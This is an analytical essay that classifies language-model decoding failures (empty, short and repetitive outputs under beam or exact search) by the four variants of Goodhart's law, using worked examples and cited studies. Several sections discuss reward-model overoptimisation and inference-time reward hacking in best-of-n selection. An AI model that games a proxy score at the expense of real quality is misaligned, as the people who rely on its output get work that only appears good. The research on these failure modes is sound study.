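# Which kind of Goodhart failure is decoding degeneration? Empty outputs, length bias and repetition under the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants

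## What does a decoder maximise, and in what four ways can a proxy fail?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and decoding uses those probabilities to produce one output, such as a translation or an answer to a question. Many decoders search for the most probable output, on the assumption that probable text is also good. This assumption works fairly well when the search is weak, but a strong search can return an empty string, a translation that stops halfway, or a single phrase that repeats until the program reaches its length limit.

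Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They differ in what breaks the link between the measure and what people wanted from it. Decoding failures seem to be a clear case of the law, but it is less clear which variant they belong to. The answer affects the remedy, because a better model will not fix a fault in the search.

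### Likelihood and the search for its maximum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens already in place. One entry in the vocabulary is an end marker, and when the decoder picks it the text is over. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

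p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁ y₂, x) × …

A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The likelihood of an output is the probability the model assigns to it, usually expressed as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the sum.

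The mode, or argmax, is the single output with the highest likelihood. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) use the term MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding for any method that aims at the mode. They acknowledge that the decoder maximises the model's probability as a proxy for what users want, which is output that is acceptable to them in some sense. It uses a proxy because nobody knows in general how to measure acceptability.

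An exact search always finds the mode, but the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different outputs of twenty tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this growth as one reason why direct maximisation is often infeasible. An exact search doesn't have to score every output. Because a text can never score higher than its own beginning, the search can drop any beginning that already scores below the best finished output found so far. Even so, most decoders that aim at the mode only approximate it.

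The crudest approximation is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once. In the version described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model computes the probability of every possible next token for each partial output in the beam. The search adds the token's log-probability to the partial output's running score, then keeps only the B best candidates, where B is the beam width. Greedy decoding is the same procedure with a width of one, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out. That paper also considers searches that follow an estimate of future reward instead of likelihood, and constructs cases where the eventual best output scores poorly early on and survives only if the width grows exponentially with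 the length of the output. Widening the beam modestly does not guarantee finding the maximum.

A small tree shows how these searches can return different captions. Suppose a model is captioning a photograph of a cat, and every caption has either two words or none. For the first token, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.45, "A" 0.35 and the end marker 0.20. After "The", it gives "cat" 0.40, "dog" 0.35 and "bird" 0.25. After "A", it gives "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.45.

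| Output | Calculation | Probability | Log-probability | Which search returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.20 | 0.2000 | −1.61 | exact search; beam width 3 |
| A cat | 0.35 × 0.55 | 0.1925 | −1.65 | beam width 2 |
| The cat | 0.45 × 0.40 | 0.1800 | −1.71 | greedy decoding |
| The dog | 0.45 × 0.35 | 0.1575 | −1.85 | none |
| A dog | 0.35 × 0.45 | 0.1575 | −1.85 | none |
| The bird | 0.45 × 0.25 | 0.1125 | −2.18 | none |

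Greedy decoding commits to "The" and outputs "The cat". A beam of width two keeps both "The" and "A", drops the end marker, and finds the slightly more probable "A cat". Exact search compares all six outputs and returns an empty caption, which is more probable still but useless.

In the tree, greedy decoding and the narrow beam both miss the mode, which is a search error. The model gives the empty caption a higher likelihood than a better caption, which is a model error. The search error hides the model error. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) describes the same pattern in real systems, where exact search frequently gives poor text, while beam search produced most of the best results of the time despite a very high rate of search errors.

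The tree is misleading in one respect, because its mode is also a common output. A decoder that sampled (drew tokens at random according to their probabilities) would return it one time in five. Real outputs are longer, so the most probable one can be very rare. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about one in a million. An empty output with a probability of one in a hundred thousand would be about ten times as probable as that sentence, but would still turn up only once in a hundred thousand samples.

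Degeneration, the usual term for these decoding failures, takes three main forms. The output can be empty, because the end marker comes first; *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) reports that Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) often found the mode to be the empty sequence. It can be too short to cover what the source text or prompt calls for. Or it can repeat itself, which *MAP’s not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) lists with empty outputs among the familiar results of searching for the mode. The type of task seems to matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, which have close to a single correct answer, but warns of generic and repetitive text in open-ended writing.

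### Goodhart's law as a problem of selection

In a 1975 piece on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this with a system that can be in any of a set of states. The goal, G, gives each state a number for how good it really is. The proxy, M, gives each state another number, which the regulator (their word for whoever does the optimising) can act on. The regulator chooses a threshold c and allows only states where M is at least c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse.

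For decoding, a state is one possible output for a given prompt, G is the quality of that text and M is its likelihood. Searching harder corresponds to raising the threshold c, and exact search is the limiting case in which only the most likely output passes. The mapping is approximate because likelihood is measured in log-probability and quality has no agreed unit, so an equation such as M = G + noise only makes sense after some rescaling. But rescaling doesn't change whether quality rises or falls as likelihood rises, which is all we need to know.

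### Regressional: selecting the noise along with the goal

The model for the regressional variant is M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. A state with a very high M probably has both a high G and large positive noise, so its G will be lower than its M suggests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height and ability are correlated, but the chosen team will be less able than the general trend predicts.

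According to Manheim and Garrabrant, every inexact proxy has this effect. The effect is mild, because raising M still raises G on average, though by less than the rise in M. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of M brings half a point of G on average.

We can therefore test whether expected quality keeps rising with likelihood. If widening the beam improves the texts more slowly than it raises their scores, regressional Goodhart is enough to explain the gap. If the texts get worse, normally distributed noise added to a normally distributed goal cannot fully explain the decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, drew this inference for a different proxy when they saw the goal rise and then fall.

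The inference depends on the shape of the noise. Demski and Garrabrant give an example of this, which they use to show that a statistical correction for noise can improve the choice. The goal is normal with variance 1, and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus ten, with even odds. A proxy value of 8 then almost certainly means a goal value of −2, while a proxy value of −8 means a goal value of 2, so the state with the higher proxy value is the worse of the two. Heavy-tailed noise does more harm because it affects the highest proxy values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise with a thicker power-law tail than the goal makes the correlation between goal and proxy negative among the highest values of M. A fall in quality is therefore evidence against the regressional variant only to the extent that we have reason to rule out such noise.

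### Extremal: leaving the region where the relation held

People trust a proxy because it tracked the goal in the cases they looked at. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into cases unlike those. Demski and Garrabrant liken this variant to extrapolation and the regressional variant to interpolation. They stress that there may be little warning, because the proxy can look sound under weak optimisation.

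Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two cases. In the first, model insufficiency, a simplified relation learned from data is approximately correct within the observed range. They write this as M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is an error that is small within that range and grows outside it. Their example is a low-degree curve that fits well because the higher-order terms hardly matter in the observed range. Selection on the curve then moves to values where those terms do matter. The failure comes from the estimate, which could have been more accurate.

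In a change in regime, the relation that people learned may be entirely correct for the region they observed. Past some value a of the proxy, a different relation holds:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

One of their examples is an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. Another is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Taken literally, with x and y as constants, the formula gives one jump at a and a steady rise on either side of it. The definition in words is broader and allows a fundamentally different kind of relation above a.

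In decoding, model insufficiency would mean that training left the model's probabilities accurate for ordinary text but wrong for odd strings, so more data or a larger model should reduce the problem. A change in regime would mean that strings of extreme likelihood differ in kind from ordinary text, so a relation learned from ordinary text would not hold for them, however well it was learned.

The test is whether quality falls as likelihood rises, and whether it does so where natural examples are rare. For decoding, the natural examples are the texts that people write and the texts that sampling from the model usually returns. Both conditions are necessary, because if quality fell as likelihood rose in the middle of the range, where ordinary texts are common, likelihood would have been a bad proxy from the start, and extreme likelihood would not be needed to explain the failure. This is apparently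 not the usual case, since *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) calls likelihood a good proxy for quality that fails when a decoder simply maximises it.

### Causal: acting on the proxy instead of selecting by it

Causal Goodhart requires an action that changes something, whereas in the regressional and extremal variants the regulator only chooses among states as they are. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who carries an umbrella in order to make it rain. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Even if the regulator understood the wind correctly, building the windmills invalidates the earlier relation.

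Their three subtypes differ in where the regulator acts:

- On a shared cause of goal and metric. A teacher trains pupils in test-taking in general, which has been one of the reasons why scores on two tests went together. With that cause pushed to its maximum, whatever relation remains between the scores comes from other factors, and it is probably weaker.
- On an intermediary, a variable that lies on the causal path from the goal to the metric. Once the regulator fixes this variable, the metric can go up while the goal stays where it was, and the two become independent.
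- On the metric itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

A regulator can also be wrong about causes without acting on any of them. Manheim and Garrabrant do not count this as causal Goodhart, because the regulator has only selected. Suppose the metric depends on the goal and on another variable X that the regulator has ignored. If X varies as the regulator expected the noise to vary, the result is a worse case of regressional Goodhart. If X varies differently, the result is model insufficiency, and if X introduces a nonlinearity, it is a change in regime. In decoding, the length of a text is an obvious candidate for X.

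Garrabrant therefore distinguishes the causal variant from the others by replacing the action with sampling and checking whether the problem goes away. For a decoder, this would mean drawing many texts at random from the model, keeping those with likelihoods as high as those of the texts that beam search builds, and comparing the two groups. If the sampled texts are good and the beam-search texts are bad, the way beam search builds texts caused the problem. If both groups are equally bad, the failure is not causal, and the fault lies in the relation between likelihood and quality.

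Two things make the test harder to run than it sounds. Texts of extreme likelihood may be so rare in sampling that the comparison needs an enormous number of draws. It is also debatable whether a decoder only selects. On one view it does, because it picks one string from all possible strings, and an empty translation is equally useless whether a search or a random draw produced it. On another view it also intervenes, because each token it picks becomes part of the context for the next one and changes the probabilities that follow. This second view helps somewhat to explain a loop of repeated phrases, but does little to explain an empty output.

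### Adversarial: a second agent that gains

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law (a claim in social science that indicators used for decisions tend to become corrupted), the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and selects states before the regulator does. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, its goal plus some other factor. The agent selects on M_A = G_A × X, its own goal times that same factor. If X averages zero, M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over the full set of states. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M_R, where X tends to be positive, so among those states a high M_A goes with a high G_A and the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

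In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive that adds its metric, M_R, to the agent's existing goal. The name comes from a story, perhaps only a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Breeding snakes is a causal intervention by the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant add a non-causal version, in which the agent only selects hard on the regulator's metric, which produces an extremal failure or worsens a regressional one.

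The second agent does not have to be a person outside the system. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and rich enough space will inevitably find some elements that implement adversarial strategies. The test is therefore whether any agent, human or not, can better achieve its goal because the decoder maximises likelihood, and whether that agent's actions caused the bad output. A useless text alone is not evidence of an agent.

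### Where the four variants have already been put to use

A single failure can test positive for more than one variant. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that they tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, from regressional to causal to extremal to adversarial. Any decoder will show some regressional effect, since likelihood is not quality, but we still need to explain why the text gets worse.

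The nearest precedent concerns reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and then used in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues optimised against such models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling (generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score), and discussed the results in terms of all four variants. They attributed the eventual decline mainly to the extremal variant, and expected no adversarial effects because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies.

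Gao and colleagues treat the causal variant more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant do. In Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model scores long answers highly because length and quality share a cause, such as how informative the answer is, so selecting on the score yields longer answers but no better ones. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, picking the best-scoring of n answers is selection that ignores a shared cause, which can produce a regressional or extremal effect but not a causal one. The stricter usage is better for decoding because it allows a separate test for the causal variant. Gao and colleagues say that in their experiments a causal effect would behave much like a regressional one, which would leave no way to tell the two apart.

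Gao and colleagues mention beam search only once, in a list of other forms of optimisation for future work. The closest later study is *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), which analyses why a wider beam can make a model's reasoning less accurate. It connects the effect to Goodhart's law through Gao and colleagues' results but does not use the four variants. Nobody appears to have classified decoding failures this way, so the classification here rests only on the argument in this report.

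## Can selecting on noise alone make wider search worse?

Noise is the simplest explanation for bad decoding. Likelihood measures quality imperfectly, and a wider beam compares more candidates, so the highest-scoring one is more likely to have been selected because of noise. If noise alone could make the chosen text worse, the regressional variant would explain the whole problem and we wouldn't need the extremal one.

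### What the regression formula predicts

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the regressional case. Write the proxy as M = G + Z, where Z is noise independent of the goal G, and let both follow a normal distribution. The expected goal at a given proxy value m is then

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the goal's share of the proxy's variance. With equal variances it is one half, so an output whose proxy is 4 above the mean has an expected goal only 2 above the mean, and noise accounts for the rest. An output whose proxy is 3 above the mean would still be a worse choice, because its expected goal is only 1.5 above the mean. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of the goal, each extra point of proxy raises the expected goal by a tenth of a point. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy never means a lower expected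 goal.

This holds for any noise whose density is log-concave, such as normal noise, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. In the earlier example, where the proxy is off by plus or minus ten, the noise has two separate peaks and so isn't log-concave, which is why a higher proxy value could go with a lower goal value.

Gao and colleagues used the formula to interpret their own curves. In their best-of-n experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the goal, while smaller reward models supplied the proxy. They fitted the goal as

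R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write, and grows slowly with n. The proxy rises roughly in a straight line, and the amount by which α falls short of that line's slope is, on their reading, the regressional loss. The βd² term produces the eventual decline that they blamed mainly on the extremal variant. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

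Decision theorists call the disappointment the optimiser's curse. Suppose several options are equally good, and we have an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard error of σ. The highest of four such estimates is on average 1.03σ too high, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77σ too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses this effect in best-of-n sampling and calls it the winner's curse. The curse is a gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its actual value, and it need not make the choice worse. Here the options are equally good, so the one with the highest estimate is no worse than any other.

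### A derivation in which wider beams do harm

Dalal and colleagues argue that the bias can make wider search worse, as well as inflate the score of the selected candidate. Their beam search works on reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, instead of tokens. At width k, the language model samples k possible next steps for each of the k partial solutions, so a scorer has k² candidates to rank.

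In their model, a pool of n candidates contains exactly one correct candidate. Its true quality is Δ higher than that of the others, and every score carries independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the n − 1 wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about

σ√(2 log(n − 1))

The correct candidate has only one draw of noise, so on average it gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest pool for which Dalal and colleagues expect search to help:

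n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates, which rules out any beam wider than one. If Δ is 3σ, the limit is 91 candidates, enough for a beam of nine. A moderately better scorer therefore permits a much wider search. The approximation is rough for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, while the exact figure is about 1.74σ. The paper also includes a more accurate expression, but the limit is based on the rough one.

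To test the theory, Dalal and colleagues ran beam search at widths 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three models of about seven or eight billion parameters generated the reasoning. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises, so the search preferred text that was more predictable to the model. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. At width 1, the model samples one step after another without any selection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors.

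| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |
| Qwen | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |

Llama lost 5.4 points under perplexity and Mistral lost 3.9, while Qwen stayed flat. Mistral gained 8.9 points under the process reward model, Llama 6.2 and Qwen 3.4. The contrast between the scorers is fairly convincing, since it was in the predicted direction for all three models. The declines under perplexity are less certain. If we treat the two widths as independent measurements, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2. A comparison matched by subject and random seed might be more precise, because part of the spread comes from differences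 in difficulty between subjects.

The experiment also differs from ordinary decoding in two ways. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it doesn't penalise length the way a sum of log-probabilities does. The pool also has at most sixteen sampled paragraphs, whereas a token-level beam search scores every possible next token, including ones that sampling would almost never produce.

### Where the harm comes from

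The derivation assumes that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, whatever its size. The fraction of correct candidates therefore falls from a half in a pool of two to a sixteenth in a pool of sixteen. Because every added candidate is wrong, the chance of picking the correct one would fall even with a fairly good scorer. At n = 1 the only candidate is correct, so a wider search can't improve on it.

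Sampling doesn't behave like this. If a model writes a correct next step half the time, about half of the steps we draw will be correct on average, whether we draw two or sixteen. The table below compares the two assumptions by giving the probability that the top-scored candidate is correct after a single selection, with Δ = σ. In the last column, each candidate again has a 50% chance of being correct, but the scores of wrong candidates have twice the standard deviation.

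| Pool size | Exactly one correct | Each correct with probability 0.5 | Same, but wrong candidates have noisier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

With one correct candidate, accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.26 as the pool grows to sixteen, but the scorer is still useful, since a random pick from sixteen would be right only 6% of the time. With a fixed share of correct candidates and equal noise, accuracy keeps rising as the pool grows. The 0.63 for a pool of two is the sum of two cases. Both candidates are correct a quarter of the time, which gives 0.25. Exactly one is correct half the time, and it scores higher than the wrong one with probability 0.76, which adds 0.38.

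This improvement doesn't depend on the particular numbers. When correct and wrong candidates have equal normal noise, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, so its winner can't be less likely to be correct. The winner's score becomes more inflated as the pool grows, but that doesn't make it the wrong choice.

Dalal and colleagues defend their assumption as the hardest case for search, and say that their limit is a lower bound on the largest safe search width. A lower bound can't show that a wider search does harm. Their theorem can't show this either, because it gives only an upper bound on the probability of choosing a wrong candidate, and that bound reaches 1 at the limit, where it no longer constrains the probability.

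The paper's case study doesn't explain how noise alone could make wider search worse. In one biology problem, a wrong step outscored a correct one by 0.009 points, and in 44% of 2,770 selections the top two were less than 0.1 apart. But choosing almost at random should give about the same accuracy as a single sample, which would explain Qwen's flat result better than a decline. The paper also reports 25 cases in which the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, and the search's answer consistently had the better score. But a search that keeps the best scores will usually end with a better score than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right, so the cases where the search corrected the single sample would probably show the same pattern.

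Dalal and colleagues also suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the top score before choosing, though they don't test this. It can't help if the scores have equal, independent noise. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking, and lowering only the top score would sometimes mean choosing a candidate less likely to be correct.

### What could explain a real decline

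If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the noise must depend on a candidate's true quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post on heavy-tailed error, shows that selecting on a proxy with independent noise, whatever its distribution, never gives a lower expected goal value than choosing at random. Independent noise has the same distribution for every candidate, so a better candidate clears any threshold at least as often as a worse one. The same reasoning applies to picking the highest score out of n. Llama and Mistral scored below the single-sample level at every width above one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this pattern "immediate decline" and lists it as one of four ways true quality can change as optimisation gets stronger.

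Noise alone can make wider search less accurate if the amount of noise depends on a candidate's quality. In the last column of the table above, accuracy first rises and then drops to 0.40, below the starting level, even though all the noise is normal and averages zero. Wrong candidates have more extreme scores in both directions, and selection keeps only the high ones. A score more than about 2.85σ above the average for wrong candidates more often belongs to a wrong candidate than to a correct one. Only about 5% of candidates score that high, so a pool of two rarely contains one, while a pool of sixteen contains at least one with a probability of roughly 0.6.

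Perplexity plausibly has noise of this kind. A fluent but wrong step is predictable text, so its content makes its score too high. Dalal and colleagues also computed perplexity over the whole sequence, including the prompt, so a candidate's score includes the scoring error from its earlier steps. Neither effect fits the assumption that each candidate has a fresh, independent error.

Work on reward models gives some support to the idea that noise is larger for some answers than for others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the quality of best-of-n answers rises and then falls as n grows. It tests a remedy that trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. With this penalty, quality kept improving as n grew. Because the penalty varies between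 answers, it changes their ranking, and this could only help if the overrated answers were concentrated among the unusual ones.

In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared always taking the top-scored of 75 candidate actions with drawing one at random, where higher-scored actions had better odds. The random draw gave only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error. The paper also found that larger pools favour candidates with overoptimistic scores, but the optimiser's curse predicts this even when search does no harm.

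### Heavy tails and the border with extremal failure

Noise has a heavy tail if extreme values are less rare than an exponential decay would make them. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that under normal distributions, a very high total score usually combines a fairly high goal value with fairly high noise, because an extreme value of either is very unlikely. Under heavy-tailed noise, the same score is more likely to come from one enormous error, so a high score gives almost no information about the goal.

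*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The paper works through several cases with independent noise. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, expected quality rises to a plateau. If the noise follows a power law, expected quality rises, then drops back to the average it had before any selection.

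The drop happens because low-quality candidates need more luck to reach a high threshold, and under a power law those that reach it tend to overshoot by more. With a threshold of 10 and the decay exponent of 3.5 that the paper uses in its plots, passing candidates have an average score of 16 if their quality is 1 and about 16.7 if it is 0. Raising the threshold further therefore removes a larger share of the good candidates than of the bad ones.

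Even mild selection can cause this. By the paper's rough rule for power-law noise, a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.9 is safe only if selection is no stricter than picking the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Searching for the single most likely text selects far more strictly than that, so if the errors in likelihood had power-law tails, even an excellent model would not prevent the problem.

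Heavy-tailed noise that is independent of the goal can only undo the gains from selection, though. For the expected goal to fall below its starting level, the noise must again depend on the goal. The same paper constructs a case in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has thicker tails where the goal is low. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal then falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse another case of dependence, in which the goal averages 1, can't go below 0, and tends to be low when errors are large. As the threshold rises, the expected goal of the candidates that pass falls towards 0, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. They call Goodhart's law "strong" only in cases like this, where the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" when the noise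 is independent and heavy-tailed and the goal has a light tail.

Dependence between a normally distributed goal and error is less dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selection still raises the goal if the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, the expected goal can fall as the proxy rises, as it does with a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5. This relation is linear, so the proxy would be misleading at every level, and people would have noticed this in ordinary text. Normal errors of this kind therefore can't explain a proxy that works at first and fails later.

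We don't know whether real scorers have heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a reward model to score 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They take this as evidence, but not proof, that the errors also have light tails. They also say that error and goal are probably not independent in practice, which matters more for our question.

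Log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so strictly speaking it has no heavy upper tail, but it can have outliers that act like one. Suppose a model's samples for some prompt have log-probabilities that average −60, with a standard deviation of 8, and the empty output has a log-probability of −11.5, six standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would produce a value that high about once in a billion draws, but the model produces the empty output about once in 100,000. We could describe this as a heavy tail or, equally well, as extremal failure, in which the highest likelihoods belong to a different kind of output, for which likelihood no longer indicates quality.

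In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the reviewer raises a similar objection to treating the error as independent noise. The reviewer argues that we usually worry about a proxy because it behaves differently in different domains. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of mannequins.

The regressional and extremal variants can both fit the same data, so it helps to ask whether we can predict which outputs the proxy will overrate. If we can't, the error behaves like noise, and regressional is the better label even if heavy tails wipe out all the gains. If the overrated outputs share a recognisable feature and are rare in ordinary text, extremal is the more informative label. Decoding failures look extremal, because independent noise would promote bad texts of every sort, whereas strong search keeps returning empty, short or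 repetitive ones.

The comparison with random choice supports the same conclusion, provided that "random" means sampled from the model. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and an empty output is no worse than those. But it is worse than a typical sampled translation. Independent noise can't make selection worse on average than sampling, however heavy its tails.

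## Does the most probable output lie outside the region where likelihood tracked quality?

The extremal variant fits only if quality falls as likelihood rises and the fall occurs where ordinary text is rare. One study collected human ratings across almost the whole range of likelihoods and also checked how often sampling reaches the part where the ratings fall.

### The likelihood trap

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* uses the term "likelihood trap" for the finding that the most likely texts are often surprisingly bad, even though likelihood and quality rise together over most of the range. The researchers gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the opening words of news articles and had it continue for exactly 30 tokens. They picked 100 continuations with widely varying likelihoods, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible"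 to "High Quality".

Average ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. Over 30 tokens, that figure means an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.14 per token. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was nonsense, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly copied the prompt. For a prompt about an American football team, the continuation at −74 was reasonable, and the one at −14 soon went back to the article's first sentence. Because all the continuations had the same length, a preference for short outputs can't explain the fall, as Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*

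The evidence is thin, though. Each point on the curve averages five continuations, so there are only 20 points across about 200 units of log-probability, and probably just a few lie above the turn. That is far too little data to justify a value as precise as −58.09. Raters also disagreed a lot. In a follow-up experiment on the same kind of task, their agreement about which of two texts was better was 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two separate groups of raters ranked the decoding methods consistently, so the averages are more reliable than the individual ratings.

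It's also unclear how many prompts the 100 texts came from. A caption in the 2021 version of *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* describes them as continuations of "a given context", but the main text refers to a large number of context-continuation pairs. If the prompts differed, the curve partly compares easy prompts with hard ones.

The log-probability at which ratings start to fall seems to vary by prompt, depending on what the model usually writes for it. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of the samples had a log-probability above −58.09, so ratings began to fall almost exactly at the upper limit of what sampling produces. For some other prompts, nearly half of the samples were above the same cutoff, and discarding them left only the worse ones, so higher likelihood still indicated better quality well above −58.09.

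*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent check, although none of its models is newer than 2024. In 300 human ratings on a five-point scale, beam search averaged 2.00, the lowest of the decoding methods, against 3.26 for human text. That fits a likelihood trap, but the paper doesn't plot ratings against likelihood, so we can't tell whether ratings rose with likelihood before they fell. It reports a correlation of 0.097 between the ratings and a detector's estimate of whether a machine wrote the text, but the detector combines predictability with variety of wording, so the correlation doesn't isolate likelihood.

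*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used a log-probability cutoff to classify answers as correct or incorrect, and accuracy fell when the cutoff rose above −1.0. This probably isn't an example of the likelihood trap, although it looks like one. A very strict cutoff rejects correct answers along with incorrect ones, which would lower accuracy even if likelihood ranked every answer properly.

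### Why the mode is atypical

The most probable outcome can be one that we almost never see. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is more probable than tails on every toss.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability of each such sequence | Number of such sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0% |
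| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0% |
| 80 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²¹% |

All heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are so many sequences with 60 heads that we get one of them about 8% of the time. The typical set, the outputs that sampling nearly always yields, consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads, which come up about 97% of the time. Their log-probabilities run from −71.4 to −63.2, and all heads is far above that range at −51.1.

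Whether the mode is typical depends on how widely the probability is spread. If the coin landed heads 99.9% of the time, 90% of runs would be all heads, so the mode would be typical.

The mode also isn't bad just because it is atypical. All heads would be a poor choice if we wanted a realistic record of the tosses, but the best one if someone paid us for every head. To classify the failure as extremal, we need a further reason why quality drops outside the typical set.

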